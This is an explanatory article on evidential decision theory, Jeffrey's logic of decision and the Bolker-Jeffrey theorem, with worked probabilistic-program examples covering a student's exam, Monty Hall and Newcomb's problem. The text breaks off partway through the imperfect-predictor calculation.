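# Evidential decision theory and its representation in probabilistic programs

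## Conditional expected utility and probabilistic programs

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule that an agent should take the action with the highest expected utility conditional on taking it. It is a normative theory, about how agents ought to choose rather than how they do choose. Richard Jeffrey set it out in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). Its main rival, causal decision theory (CDT), dates from the 1970s, and philosophers still disagree about which is correct. The two theories recommend the same action in most everyday decisions, but they can differ when an action is a sign of something good or bad that it does not cause.

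A probabilistic program draws random values and can restrict its runs to those that satisfy a condition. Some programming languages have a statement for this conditioning. The average utility over the runs in which the agent takes a given action is that action's conditional expected utility, which EDT maximises. Di Lavore and Román (2023), in *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories*, put the theory in this form and wrote working code for several well-known decision problems.

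### Probability, utility and news value

A decision problem starts with a set of actions, and the agent will perform exactly one of them. *An Introduction to Evidential Decision Theory*, a primer that follows Jeffrey's approach, treats an action as a proposition that the agent can make true or false at will, such as "you eat the ice cream". Each action can lead to various outcomes, and the description of an outcome must specify everything the agent cares about.

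The probability of a proposition B, written P(B), is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how confident the agent is that B is true. The conditional probability of B given A is

P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A),

and the definition applies only when P(A) is greater than zero. In effect one throws away every possibility in which A is false and scales up what is left until it adds up to one again.

Conditional probability measures evidence, and one event can be evidence for another without influencing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias. To put numbers on the example, suppose that the coin's probability of landing heads is either 0.9 or 0.1, and that both are equally likely. The probability of heads on the first toss is then 0.5. The probability of heads on both of the first two tosses is 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.01 =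 0.41, so the probability of heads on the second toss given heads on the first is 0.41 / 0.5 = 0.82. The first toss does not affect the second, but heads on the first toss is evidence that the coin is biased toward heads.

The utility U(o) is a number that expresses how much the agent wants the outcome o. The expected utility of an uncertain prospect is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. One defence of averaging appeals to the law of large numbers. Over a long series of identical and independent decisions, the average utility per decision will almost certainly be close to the expected utility. *An Introduction to Evidential Decision Theory* concedes that agents seldom face such a series, and puts more weight on theorems that derive expected utility from axioms about preference. Jeffrey contributed his own version of this kind of argument.

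Put conditional probabilities into the average and the result is the central formula of EDT:

V(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o),

where the sum runs over all outcomes o. The rule is to choose the action a with the highest V(a); if two actions tie, either will do. V(a) is the conditional expected utility of a. Philosophers also call it the news value of a, because it measures how welcome it would be for the agent to learn, as a piece of news, that it was going to do a.

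### A student before an exam

A student is deciding whether to study. She will pass with probability 0.8 if she studies and with probability 0.3 if she does not. Passing is worth 10 to her and studying costs her 2, which gives four possible outcomes with these utilities:

| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Study | 8 | −2 |
| Stay idle | 10 | 0 |

Idleness is better by 2 in both columns. The student might therefore reason that studying is wasted effort whether she is going to pass or fail, so she may as well not study. An action that does better than another in every column dominates it, and dominance seems to be a conclusive reason to choose the dominant action.

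Adding a probability of passing does not help as long as it is a single unconditional number. Call it p. Studying then scores 8p − 2(1 − p) = 10p − 2, idleness scores 10p, and idleness wins by 2 whatever p may be. The mistake is to use the same p in both rows when the student's chance of passing depends on the row. With conditional probabilities the figures are

V(study) = 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × (−2) = 6

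V(idle) = 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 0 = 3.

Studying has an expected utility 3 higher than not studying, because it raises the probability of a result worth 10 by 0.5 but itself has a utility of −2. If it raised the probability by less than 0.2, not studying would have the higher expected utility.

The chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, from the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, gives the example of another student deciding whether to study. Her utilities are 1 for passing after studying, −8 for failing after studying, 5 for passing without studying and −2 for failing without studying. She puts her chance of passing at 0.9 if she studies and 0.2 if she does not. Studying has a conditional expected utility of 0.1 and not studying has one of −0.6, so studying is again the better choice, even though failing after studying is by far her worst outcome.

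One can also repair the dominance argument by redrawing the table's columns, which have to be independent of the rows. The chapter distinguishes three senses of independence. Passing is logically independent of studying, since all four combinations are possible, and this is probably why the table looks harmless at first. But passing is not probabilistically independent of studying, because studying changes its probability, or causally independent, because studying has an effect on it. If studying never turns a pass into a fail, suitable columns would be "passes either way", with probability 0.3, "passes only if she studies", with probability 0.5, and "fails either way", with probability 0.2. Studying is worth 8, 8 and −2 in these three columns, and idleness is worth 10, 0 and 0. Neither row dominates, and the weighted averages are 6 and 3 as before. The formula for V(a) makes the search for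 such columns unnecessary, which is a large part of its practical appeal.

### Causal decision theory and intervention

Evidential decision theorists require the columns to be probabilistically independent, while causal decision theorists require them to be causally independent. Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should take the action whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. An intervention sets a variable from outside, which removes the variable's dependence on its causes. Observing the variable leaves that dependence in place, so the observation carries information about the causes.

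We can write CDT with a formula of the same form as EDT's, changing only how the agent supposes the action. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* illustrates the difference with two conditionals about Germany. If Germany did have nuclear weapons in 1944, something must have prevented their use, since we know Hitler never used them. If Germany had had nuclear weapons in 1944, Hitler would probably have used them. In the first, we add the supposition to what we already believe and adjust our other beliefs to fit, which is how conditional probability works. In the second, we imagine a world like ours up to 1944 and work out what would happen from there. EDT weights outcomes by their probability under the first kind of supposition, and CDT weights them by their probability under the second.

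Studying is evidence of a pass because it helps to cause one, so both theories give the student the same values, 6 against 3. Defenders of EDT consider it an advantage that their formula needs only probabilities and utilities, and no account of causation, which philosophers have found hard to define. Causal theorists reply, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, that a good decision aims to produce a good outcome rather than evidence of one.

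### A notation for decision problems

Di Lavore, Jacobs and Román (2024), in *A Simple Formal Language for Probabilistic Decision Problems*, describe a small language, adapted from the notation of the programming language Haskell, whose programs a reader can evaluate with pen and paper. Four elements are enough for the purpose:

- An arrow draws a random value and gives it a name. The line "coin ← UNIFORM{heads, tails}" tosses a fair coin.
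- CASE makes a draw depend on earlier values, by listing a distribution for each value they might have.
- OBSERVE discards every run in which a stated equation is false.
- RETURN ends the program and keeps only the variables in its brackets.

The language has a formal semantics in category theory, but calculating by hand requires only a list, beside each line, of the combinations of values possible at that point and their probabilities. A draw splits each combination into one for each possible outcome and multiplies its probability by the probability of that outcome. An OBSERVE statement removes the combinations that fail its condition and leaves the other probabilities unchanged, so the total may fall below one.

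Such a list is a subdistribution, an assignment of probabilities that may add up to less than one because the program has discarded some runs. The total probability that remains after the OBSERVE statements is the validity. Normalisation divides every entry by the validity, so that the entries add up to one and form the conditional distribution. This is the same as dividing by P(A) in the definition of conditional probability, and in both cases the result is undetermined when the divisor is zero. This is a problem for an agent who is certain that it will not take some action.

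### The student's choice as a program

The program below describes the student's situation and then observes that she studies. The right-hand column holds the subdistribution after each line.

| | Statement | Subdistribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | action ← UNIFORM{study, idle} | 0.5 (study) + 0.5 (idle) |
| 2 | result ← CASE action OF study ↦ 0.8 pass + 0.2 fail; idle ↦ 0.3 pass + 0.7 fail | 0.40 (study, pass) + 0.10 (study, fail) + 0.15 (idle, pass) + 0.35 (idle, fail) |
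| 3 | OBSERVE(action = study) | 0.40 (study, pass) + 0.10 (study, fail) |
| 4 | utility ← CASE (action, result) OF (study, pass) ↦ 8; (study, fail) ↦ −2; (idle, pass) ↦ 10; (idle, fail) ↦ 0 | 0.40 (study, pass, 8) + 0.10 (study, fail, −2) |
| 5 | RETURN(utility) | 0.40 (8) + 0.10 (−2) |

The validity is 0.40 + 0.10 = 0.5. Normalisation turns the last line into a utility of 8 with probability 0.8 and −2 with probability 0.2, so the mean is 6. For the other action, line 3 becomes OBSERVE(action = idle), and the program returns a utility of 10 with weight 0.15 and 0 with weight 0.35. The validity is again 0.5, the normalised probabilities are 0.3 and 0.7, and the mean is 3.

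Line 1 supplies the action prior, the probability that the program gives to each action before any action is observed. It does not mean that the student will decide by tossing a coin. The program needs a prior because OBSERVE can only select among runs that exist, and Di Lavore and Román use an even split because they consider it uninformative. In this program, the choice of prior does not affect the answer. If line 1 gave studying a probability of 0.1, the surviving entries in the first run would be 0.08 and 0.02, the validity would be 0.1, and dividing by it would still give 0.8 and 0.2.

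The prior does matter if the averages are not normalised. With probabilities of 0.1 for studying and 0.9 for idleness, the unnormalised averages are 0.1 × 6 = 0.6 and 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, so idleness appears better. An agent that compared these numbers would favour whatever it already expected itself to do. It therefore needs to divide each run's average by the probability of that run's action before comparing runs.

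Nothing inside the program chooses anything. The student figures in it as a random variable like any other, and the choice takes place in a loop around the program:

```
for each action x:
    run the program with OBSERVE(action = x)
    divide by the validity
    V(x) = mean of the returned utilities
choose the x with the highest V(x)
```

The Haskell code of Di Lavore and Román has the same structure. Each decision problem is a function that takes a candidate action or strategy as its argument, samples the situation, observes that the agent's action or strategy equals the argument, and returns the outcome. A second function normalises the result and computes its mean. A third, `argmax`, returns the candidate with the highest mean.

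The observations in the loop are hypothetical. While she deliberates, the student has not observed herself doing anything, and at most one of the two observations will come true. One way to make sense of them is to think of oneself as a detached observer of one's own actions, as a reply in the discussion under *An Introduction to Evidential Decision Theory* recommends. Someone who watched the student study all week and knew the figures in line 2 would put her chance of passing at 0.8. EDT has the student use that observer's probabilities for each action she might take. The same commenter admits that a detached observer's position is a strange one to make a decision from.

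### The model and the rule

The loop returns a recommendation for any program. When people reach different verdicts on a decision problem, it helps to know whether they disagree about whether the program models the situation correctly, or about whether an agent should choose by observing each action in turn and comparing the mean utilities.

A dispute about the model can be hard to spot in ordinary language. Di Lavore and colleagues show this with the Monty Hall problem, in which a car stands behind one of three doors and goats stand behind the other two. The player picks the middle door. The host, who knows where the car is, must open a different door that hides a goat, and opens the left one. If the car is behind the middle door, the host chose at random between the other two; if it is behind the right door, the host had to open the left. After the statement OBSERVE(host = left), the middle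 door has weight 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6 and the right door has weight 1/3. These weights sum to a validity of 1/2, so the normalised probabilities are 1/3 and 2/3, and the player should switch.

In a variant by Jeffrey Rosenthal, the host slips on a banana peel and accidentally knocks open the left door, and there happens to be no car behind it. The program now draws only the position of the car and observes that it is not behind the left door. The middle and right doors keep a weight of 1/3 each and the validity is 2/3, so after normalisation each of them has probability 1/2 and switching gains nothing. The player sees the same open door and goat in both stories, but whether switching helps depends on how the door was opened.

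Normalising by hand can give the wrong answer in the Monty Hall calculation. Di Lavore and colleagues prove that normalising the running subdistribution after every line and forgetting the validities does not change the final answer. However, normalising a later part of the program separately for each possible input, and then combining the results, can change it. Suppose someone treats the host's move and its observation as one piece. Half of the runs survive this piece if the car is behind the middle door, and all of them survive if it is behind the right door. Separate normalisation raises the half to one, which removes the information that the host gave away and makes the two doors equally likely, the popular wrong answer to the original puzzle.

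Di Lavore and colleagues conclude from examples like these that proper formalisation dispels confusion. That seems right for Monty Hall, where only arithmetic remains once both sides agree on a program, but it is less clear for decision problems in general. In the student's program, lines 1, 2 and 4 describe an exam and what the student wants from it, while line 3 and the loop implement EDT. A causal decision theorist could accept every number in the description and still object to line 3. They would instead intervene by deleting the draw in line 1 and setting the action to "study" or "idle" directly. Di Lavore and Román mention such interventions as the tool CDT uses, and leave a full comparison of the theories to later work.

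In the student's case, intervening on the action gives the same result as observing it. With the action set to "study", line 2 yields a pass with probability 0.8, no runs are discarded, and the mean utility is 6. With the action set to "idle", the mean is 3. The results agree because line 1 draws the action from the prior alone, so observing the action gives information only about its effects. They could differ only if the program made the action depend on something that also affects the outcome, or included an OBSERVE statement that ties the action to a fact the agent cannot change.

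## Jeffrey's logic of decision

The formula V(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o) gives a value to actions. In Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (second edition 1983), it is a special case of a rule that gives a value to any proposition, including ones the agent cannot affect. The book is also the source of Jeffrey's rule for updating on uncertain evidence. Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) contains the theory of choice under uncertainty best known among economists. Jeffrey's theory differs from Savage's mainly in the objects to which it assigns probabilities and utilities.

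### Savage's states, outcomes and acts

Savage separates states, outcomes and acts. States are features of the world that the agent is uncertain about and cannot control. Outcomes are the good or bad things that matter to her. An act is a function that assigns an outcome to each state, and its expected utility is

U(f) = Σ P(s) × u(f(s)),

where the sum runs over the states s and the probability P(s) is the same for every act.

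The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives the example of someone deciding whether to take an umbrella on a stroll. The states are rain and no rain. Without the umbrella, she will have a miserable wet stroll if it rains and a very comfortable one if it does not, while with it she will have a comfortable stroll either way. Savage proved that if an agent's preferences satisfy certain axioms, they determine her probabilities and utilities, but his proof requires her to rank every function from states to outcomes. Two states and three outcomes give nine functions, and she could carry out only two of them. One of the other seven gives her a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains.

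Describing the outcomes in more detail makes this worse. Savage's axioms require an outcome to be equally good in every state. Lemonade is better on a hot day, so the outcome has to be "I drink lemonade in hot weather", and the agent must then rank an act that produces this outcome even when the weather is cold. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, Gaifman and Liu showed in 2018 that essentially the same result needs only two acts that each have the same outcome in every state.

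Savage's states must also be probabilistically independent of the acts, which is why the student's table needed columns such as "passes only if she studies". A smoker deciding whether to quit can't use possible lifespans as states, because how long she lives depends on whether she quits. She would need states that describe how her body would respond to smoking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy identifies a circularity in this requirement. The theory is supposed to derive an agent's beliefs from her preferences, but whoever draws up the table must already know which states she believes to be independent of her acts.

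### Acts as propositions

Jeffrey treats states, acts and outcomes all as propositions. One can think of a proposition as the set of possible worlds in which it is true. "It rains", "I take my umbrella" and "I stay dry" are all propositions, and the agent has a probability and a desirability for each of them. An act is special only because the agent can make it true if she wants to.

One reason for this choice is that outcomes are hard to distinguish from uncertain prospects. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, takes up one of Savage's examples of an outcome, a refreshing swim with friends. The swimmer might get cramp and might then drown, so how much she wants the swim depends on how likely she thinks these things are. Savage needs outcomes whose value does not depend on further probabilities, whereas Jeffrey can let every prospect be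 divided into more specific ones without end.

Another reason is the way prospects combine. Savage builds gambles, such as fine weather tomorrow if a coin lands heads and a storm if it lands tails. No coin can control the weather, so to rank this gamble the agent must imagine a world with different causal relations. Jeffrey combines propositions with "or", and each proposition keeps the probability the agent actually gives it. Broome reports that Jeffrey considered this the main advantage of his theory.

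*Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, a LessWrong post, defends Jeffrey's approach as a model of agents who are part of the world they reason about. Such a model should include every proposition the agent can entertain, including those about her own choices, and leave out anything she considers impossible. The post argues that Savage's framework does neither. A commenter replies that one can broaden Savage's definitions of state, act and consequence to include the agent's own choices. This seems right, but the framework would still contain acts the agent considers impossible.

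The student's program in the previous section follows Jeffrey because it draws her action from a distribution, just as it draws the exam result. A program in Savage's style would take the action as an input, draw only a state, and compute the outcome from both. It would need no prior over actions and no observation of the action.

### The averaging axiom

Jeffrey calls the value of a proposition its desirability, written des(A). If A is an action, des(A) is its news value V(A). Desirability obeys the averaging axiom: for any incompatible propositions A and B,

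des(A or B) = [P(A) des(A) + P(B) des(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

The desirability of "A or B" is thus the average of the desirabilities of A and B, weighted by probability. In the student's program, "she studies and passes" has probability 0.40 and desirability 8, and "she studies and fails" has probability 0.10 and desirability −2. "She studies" is true if one of these is true, so its desirability is (0.40 × 8 − 0.10 × 2) / 0.50 = 6, as before.

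The axiom also applies to propositions that the student cannot simply choose to make true. The probability that she studies and passes is 0.40, and the probability that she passes without studying is 0.15, so des(pass) = (0.40 × 8 + 0.15 × 10) / 0.55, or about 8.55. This is how welcome the news of a pass would be if she did not know whether she was going to study. It depends on the action prior. If she gave studying a probability of only 0.1, des(pass) would rise to about 9.54, because a pass would be more likely to have come without studying, while des(study) would still be 6.

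Isaac Levi objected in 1991 that probabilities for an agent's own acts have no sensible interpretation. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, James Joyce and Wlodek Rabinowicz both replied in 2002 that these probabilities are meaningful and often necessary for deliberation.

The formula of EDT follows from the averaging axiom in a few steps. Take an action A and any proposition S. There are two incompatible ways for A to be true, "A and S" and "A and not S", and their probabilities add up to P(A). The axiom therefore gives

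V(A) = [P(A and S) V(A and S) + P(A and not S) V(A and not S)] / P(A),

and by the definition of conditional probability this is

V(A) = P(S | A) V(A and S) + P(not S | A) V(A and not S).

We can split each of the two parts again, as often as we like. A partition is a set of propositions of which exactly one is true. For any partition into states S,

V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × V(A and S).

If A and S together settle everything the agent cares about, V(A and S) is the utility of an outcome. The outcomes themselves can also serve as the states, which gives the formula at the start of this section. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* calls this the state-free method and recommends it when suitable states are hard to find. Suppose an agent can take £10 or toss a coin for £20 or nothing, and nobody will toss the coin if she takes the £10. "Heads" and "tails" are awkward columns when there may be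 no toss. The state-free method needs only the outcomes of each option, and if utility equals money, both options are worth 10.

### Partition invariance

Since the derivation works for any S, an action has the same value whichever partition we use, a property called partition invariance. For example, suppose the student's exam is equally likely to be easy or hard, whatever she does. If she studies, she will pass an easy exam with probability 0.95 and a hard one with probability 0.65, so her overall chance of passing is 0.8, as before. Studying is worth 0.95 × 8 − 0.05 × 2 = 7.5 if the exam is easy and 0.65 × 8 − 0.35 × 2 = 4.5 if it is hard.

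| Partition | Calculation | V(study) |
|---|---|---|
| Pass, fail | 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × (−2) | 6 |
| Easy, hard | 0.5 × 7.5 + 0.5 × 4.5 | 6 |
| Easy and pass, easy and fail, hard and pass, hard and fail | 0.475 × 8 + 0.025 × (−2) + 0.325 × 8 + 0.175 × (−2) | 6 |

Savage's formula is not invariant in this way. For the student, it gives idleness the higher expected utility if the states are "pass" and "fail", but studying the higher expected utility if the states are the three columns that describe whether studying would make a difference.

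Savage would reject "pass" and "fail" as states, since they depend on the act. Joyce (2000), in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, argues that Savage's formula has a problem even when the states are independent of the act. The formula is certain to be correct only if the act and the state together settle everything the agent cares about, and real-life decisions are never described in that much detail. Joyce concludes that every acceptable theory of rational choice must be partition invariant. Jeffrey's formula can use a coarse description because V(A and S) is itself an average over whatever the description leaves open.

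In a program, choosing a finer partition means splitting a variable or adding a new one. Here the student's program also draws the difficulty of the exam:

```
action ← UNIFORM{study, idle}
exam ← UNIFORM{easy, hard}
result ← CASE (action, exam) OF
    (study, easy) ↦ 0.95 pass + 0.05 fail
    (study, hard) ↦ 0.65 pass + 0.35 fail
    (idle, easy)  ↦ 0.50 pass + 0.50 fail
    (idle, hard)  ↦ 0.10 pass + 0.90 fail
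OBSERVE(action = study)
```

The utility lines and the RETURN statement are unchanged. After the observation, four combinations remain, with weights 0.2375 (easy, pass), 0.0125 (easy, fail), 0.1625 (hard, pass) and 0.0875 (hard, fail). RETURN(utility) drops the difficulty and merges the combinations with equal utilities, which leaves 0.40 (8) + 0.10 (−2). This is the subdistribution that the shorter program returned, so the mean is again 6. The mean for idleness is again 3.

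A programmer can therefore describe a situation in as much or as little detail as is convenient, so long as the probabilities of the finer cases add up to those of the coarser ones. This condition is easy to break by accident. If a programmer splits "fail" into "narrow fail" and "bad fail" and then draws uniformly from the three results, the chance of a pass falls from 1/2 to 1/3, which changes the model. Another mistake is to compute a mean for each branch and combine the means with the wrong weights. The correct weight is P(S | A), the branch's share of the runs that satisfy the observation. Ignoring how many runs remain in each branch also produces the wrong answer to the Monty Hall problem.

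### The Bolker–Jeffrey theorem

The student's probabilities and utilities were given in her problem. One can also start from an agent's preferences and ask whether any probabilities and desirabilities fit them. These preferences are between propositions. In Joyce's reading, the agent prefers A to B if she would rather learn that A is true than that B is. The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the central result in his 1966 dissertation, and *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability* (Bolker 1967) stated it for Jeffrey's model.

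The theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are transitive and continuous, and that they rank every proposition except the impossible one. It also assumes that every possible proposition divides into smaller possible ones. The two distinctive axioms are averaging and impartiality.

The averaging axiom is stated in terms of preferences, without numbers. Suppose A and B are incompatible. If the agent prefers A to B, she must rank "A or B" strictly between them; if she is indifferent between A and B, she must rank "A or B" level with both. Averaging resembles the independence axiom of other expected utility theories but is much weaker, because independence applies to mixtures of two prospects in any proportions, while averaging applies only to the proportions given by the agent's own probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that averaging does not directly conflict with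 the choices in Allais' paradox, a well-known set of preferences that violate independence and many people find reasonable.

Impartiality is harder to motivate. Suppose that A and B each have a desirability of 0, and that C, which is incompatible with both, has desirability 10 and probability 0.2. If A and B also have probability 0.2 each, then "A or C" and "B or C" both have a desirability of 5. If the probability of A were 0.3 instead, "A or C" would have a desirability of only 4, because A would have more weight in the average. So if an agent is indifferent between A and B, we can test whether she considers them equally probable by forming the disjunction of each with a third proposition and checking whether she is indifferent between the results. Impartiality requires the test to have the same outcome for every third proposition that is incompatible with A and B and that she does not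 rank equally with them.

Jeffrey admitted that this axiom has little independent appeal, writing that "the axiom is there because we need it". Broome objects that the explanation of the axiom already relies on expected utility, which the theorem is supposed to establish. But Savage has an axiom that serves the same purpose by swapping the prizes attached to two events, and Broome thinks the same objection applies to it.

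If the preferences satisfy all of these conditions, there is a probability function P and a desirability function des such that the averaging equation holds and the agent prefers A to B exactly when des(A) is greater than des(B). Bolker, in *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision*, explains des as a quotient,

des(A) = value(A) / P(A),

where value(A) is the total of probability times utility over all the ways in which A can be true. Both value and probability add up over incompatible propositions. In a program that observes A, value(A) is the average before normalisation and P(A) is the validity. For the student who studies, they are 3 and 0.5, and the quotient is 6.

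Averaging and continuity are not enough to give an agent a probability and a value without impartiality. Bolker shows that if an agent's preferences satisfy these two conditions, there is always a function of a number x and a proposition A that is additive over incompatible propositions, increases with x and is zero exactly when x equals des(A). But only impartiality guarantees that one such function has the form x × P(A) − value(A).

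No finite program satisfies the assumption that every proposition divides further. The student's original program has four combinations of action and result, and it does not divide "she studies and passes" any further. The usual defence of the assumption is that one can always split a proposition according to how some coin would land. One could add any number of irrelevant coin tosses to the program without changing the value of any action, because of partition invariance.

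### Two agents with the same preferences

Bolker's axioms determine much less about an agent's probabilities and utilities than Savage's, which determine the probabilities uniquely and the utilities up to a choice of zero and unit, which is also how the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales differ.

Take two people, Ann and Bea, who care only about tomorrow's weather. Ann gives sun a probability of 0.3, cloud 0.1 and rain 0.6, and their desirabilities for her are 2, 0 and −1. Bea gives sun 0.6, cloud 0.1 and rain 0.3, with desirabilities 1, 0 and −2. Ann considers rain twice as likely as sun, and Bea considers sun twice as likely as rain. The averaging axiom gives the desirabilities of the combinations:

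| News | Ann | Bea |
|---|---|---|
| Sun | 2 | 1 |
| Sun or cloud | 1.5 | 0.86 |
| Cloud | 0 | 0 |
| Sun or rain | 0 | 0 |
| Cloud or rain | −0.86 | −1.5 |
| Rain | −1 | −2 |

Ann and Bea rank the six pieces of news in the same order, with the same tie. Bea thinks sun is more likely than Ann does but cares less about it, and she thinks rain is less likely but cares more about it. For both, the product of probability and desirability is 0.6 for sun, 0 for cloud and −0.6 for rain, so each difference in belief offsets a difference in desire.

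Bolker's uniqueness theorem describes all such pairs. A second probability P′ and desirability des′ represent the same preferences as P and des exactly when there are numbers a, b, c and d with

P′(A) = P(A) × (c × des(A) + d)

des′(A) = (a × des(A) + b) / (c × des(A) + d),

where ad − bc is positive, c × des(A) + d is positive for every A, and the new probabilities add up to one. The equation for des′ is a fractional linear transformation. With c = 0 and d = 1 it reduces to an ordinary change of zero and unit, and the probabilities stay the same. To get from Ann to Bea, set a = 1, b = 0, c = 0.5 and d = 1.

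With b = 0 and d = 1, the conditions allow any c between −0.5 and 1 in Ann's case, so her preferences are compatible with any probability of sun between 0 and 0.9. The probability of cloud is always 0.1, because she ranks cloud equally with a proposition that is certain to be true, and the transformation does not change the probability of any proposition ranked this way.

Savage could tell Ann and Bea apart by offering each a prize that she can stake on sun or rain. If each values the prize equally in any weather, Ann will choose rain and Bea will choose sun. Savage assumes preferences over such gambles for every event, but Jeffrey does not. Broome attributes Jeffrey's looser result to this difference in the preference data.

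The ambiguity does not affect what EDT recommends, because EDT compares only the desirabilities of the available actions, and every representation of an agent's preferences ranks them in the same order. But the ambiguity is a problem for anyone who hopes to infer beliefs from preferences, as many economists do, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that this helps explain why Jeffrey's theory has had so little influence in economics.

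### Proposals for restoring uniqueness

The probabilities are again unique if the agent's desirabilities have no upper or lower limit. Any c other than zero would then make c × des(A) + d negative for some proposition, so the probabilities cannot change. Joyce thinks rational agents should not have unbounded desirabilities, because of problems like the St. Petersburg paradox, in which a gamble on ever larger prizes has infinite expected utility. Broome is less worried, since building this gamble means attaching artificial probabilities to the prizes, which Jeffrey's theory does not allow. But Broome admits that it is unclear what in an agent's preferences would make her desirabilities unbounded, so it is hard to tell whether the condition is reasonable.

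Joyce proposes adding axioms about belief. The agent then ranks propositions by her confidence in them, as well as by preference. If Ann is more confident of rain than of sun, c must be below 0.25, which rules out Bea's probabilities. Joyce shows that exactly one probability function remains if the confidence ranking is complete, satisfies standard axioms due to de Finetti and Villegas, and fits the agent's preferences in the right way.

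Richard Bradley's proposal also uses only preferences, but extends them to conditional propositions, such as "if it rains, the match will be off". With some further axioms for conditionals, the probabilities are again unique. Joyce objects that one version of this approach assumes that for any X and Y, there is a further proposition Z such that the agent would rank "Y and Z" equally with X. If Y is dreadful and X is delightful, there may be no such Z. Joyce makes a similar complaint about Savage, whose uniqueness result also depends on prospects that an agent may have no plausible way to imagine.

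Adding beliefs directly seems the most natural of these remedies. Joyce gives the example of a Buddhist who has extinguished all desire. This person has no preferences to infer beliefs from, but can still think that some events are unlikely and that some things are evidence for others. A commenter on *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* would go further, dropping the derivation from preferences and starting from the laws of probability and the averaging axiom. A probabilistic program already works like this, since its author writes the probabilities and utilities into it.

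### Desirability as a guide to choice

One can accept Jeffrey's account of desirability without accepting that an agent should always choose the most desirable action. Broome defends the account as a theory of how good prospects are, but thinks it may be mistaken as a theory of what to do. Joyce is a causal decision theorist, but argues that CDT needs Jeffrey's equation too. CDT as usually formulated is not partition invariant, and Joyce repairs it by replacing the ordinary conditional probabilities in Jeffrey's equation with probabilities under the supposition that the agent intervenes to perform the act. On this view, "all value is news value viewed from some epistemic perspective", and evidential and causal decision theory disagree only about which perspective an agent should take towards her own actions.

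According to Skyrms's *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* (1990), Newcomb's problem and similar examples convinced Jeffrey that the most desirable act is not always the one to choose, so he added a further condition, ratifiability, within the same framework.

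## Newcomb's problem as a program

In Newcomb's problem, an agent's choice is strong evidence about whether a box contains a large prize but has no effect on what the box contains. EDT recommends one option and CDT the other. According to *Newcombs problem* (Román, 2025), William Newcomb posed the problem in 1960 and discussed it with Martin Gardner and Robert Nozick, but never published it. Nozick introduced it to philosophers in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969). He reported that people divided almost evenly over the answer, with "large numbers thinking that the opposing half is just being silly".

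### Two boxes and a perfect predictor

A transparent box holds a small prize, and an opaque box holds either a large prize or nothing. The agent can take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A predictor has already predicted which the agent will choose. It put the large prize in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing and left the box empty otherwise. The agent knows all of this except the prediction, and nobody can change the contents now.

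The prizes are usually $1,000 and $1,000,000. Di Lavore and colleagues use $1 and $10, which give the following payoffs. Utility here equals money.

| | Predicted one box | Predicted two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $10 | $0 |
| Take two boxes | $11 | $1 |

The program for a perfect predictor draws the prediction and the choice separately, then discards every run in which they differ. In the right-hand column, the prediction comes before the choice.

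| | Statement | Subdistribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | prediction ← UNIFORM{one, two} | 0.5 (one) + 0.5 (two) |
| 2 | choice ← UNIFORM{one, two} | 0.25 (one, one) + 0.25 (one, two) + 0.25 (two, one) + 0.25 (two, two) |
| 3 | OBSERVE(prediction = choice) | 0.25 (one, one) + 0.25 (two, two) |
| 4 | payoff ← CASE (prediction, choice) OF (one, one) ↦ 10; (one, two) ↦ 11; (two, one) ↦ 0; (two, two) ↦ 1 | 0.25 (one, one, 10) + 0.25 (two, two, 1) |
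| 5 | OBSERVE(choice = one) | 0.25 (one, one, 10) |
| 6 | RETURN(payoff) | 0.25 (10) |

The validity is 0.25, and normalising the last line gives $10 with probability 1. If line 5 observes "two" instead, the program returns 0.25 (1), which normalises to $1 with probability 1. EDT therefore recommends taking one box.

Only line 3, which describes the predictor, connects the prediction with the choice. Line 5 uses the same kind of statement but, like the observation in the student's program, it is part of EDT rather than the description of the situation. Line 4 lists payoffs of $11 and $0, but no run that satisfies line 3 produces them.

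### Imperfect prediction and the break-even accuracy

Di Lavore and colleagues model a predictor that is right 80% of the time by replacing the strict test in line 3 with a noisy one. A new variable, "correctness", is true with probability 0.8 if the prediction matches the choice and with probability 0.2 if it does not. The program then keeps only the runs in which this variable is true.

| | Statement | Subdistribution |
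|---|---|---|
| 1 | prediction ← UNIFORM{one, two} | 0.5 (one) + 0.5 (two) |
| 2 | choice ← UNIFORM{one, two} | 0.25 for each of the four combinations |
| 3 | correctness ← CASE (prediction, choice) OF match ↦ 0.8 true + 0.2 false; mismatch ↦ 0.2 true + 0.8 false | each combination splits into a true part and a false part |
| 4 | OBSERVE(correctness = true) | 0.20 (one, one) + 0.05 (one, two) + 0.05 (two, one) + 0.20 (two, two) |
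| 5 | payoff ← CASE (prediction, choice) OF … as before | 0.20 (one, one, 10) + 0.05 (one, two, 11) + 0.05 (two, one, 0) + 0.20 (two, two, 1) |
| 6 | OBSERVE(choice = one) | 0.20 (one, one, 10) + 0.05 (two, one, 0) |
| 7 | RETURN(payoff) | 0.20 (10) + 0.05 (0) |

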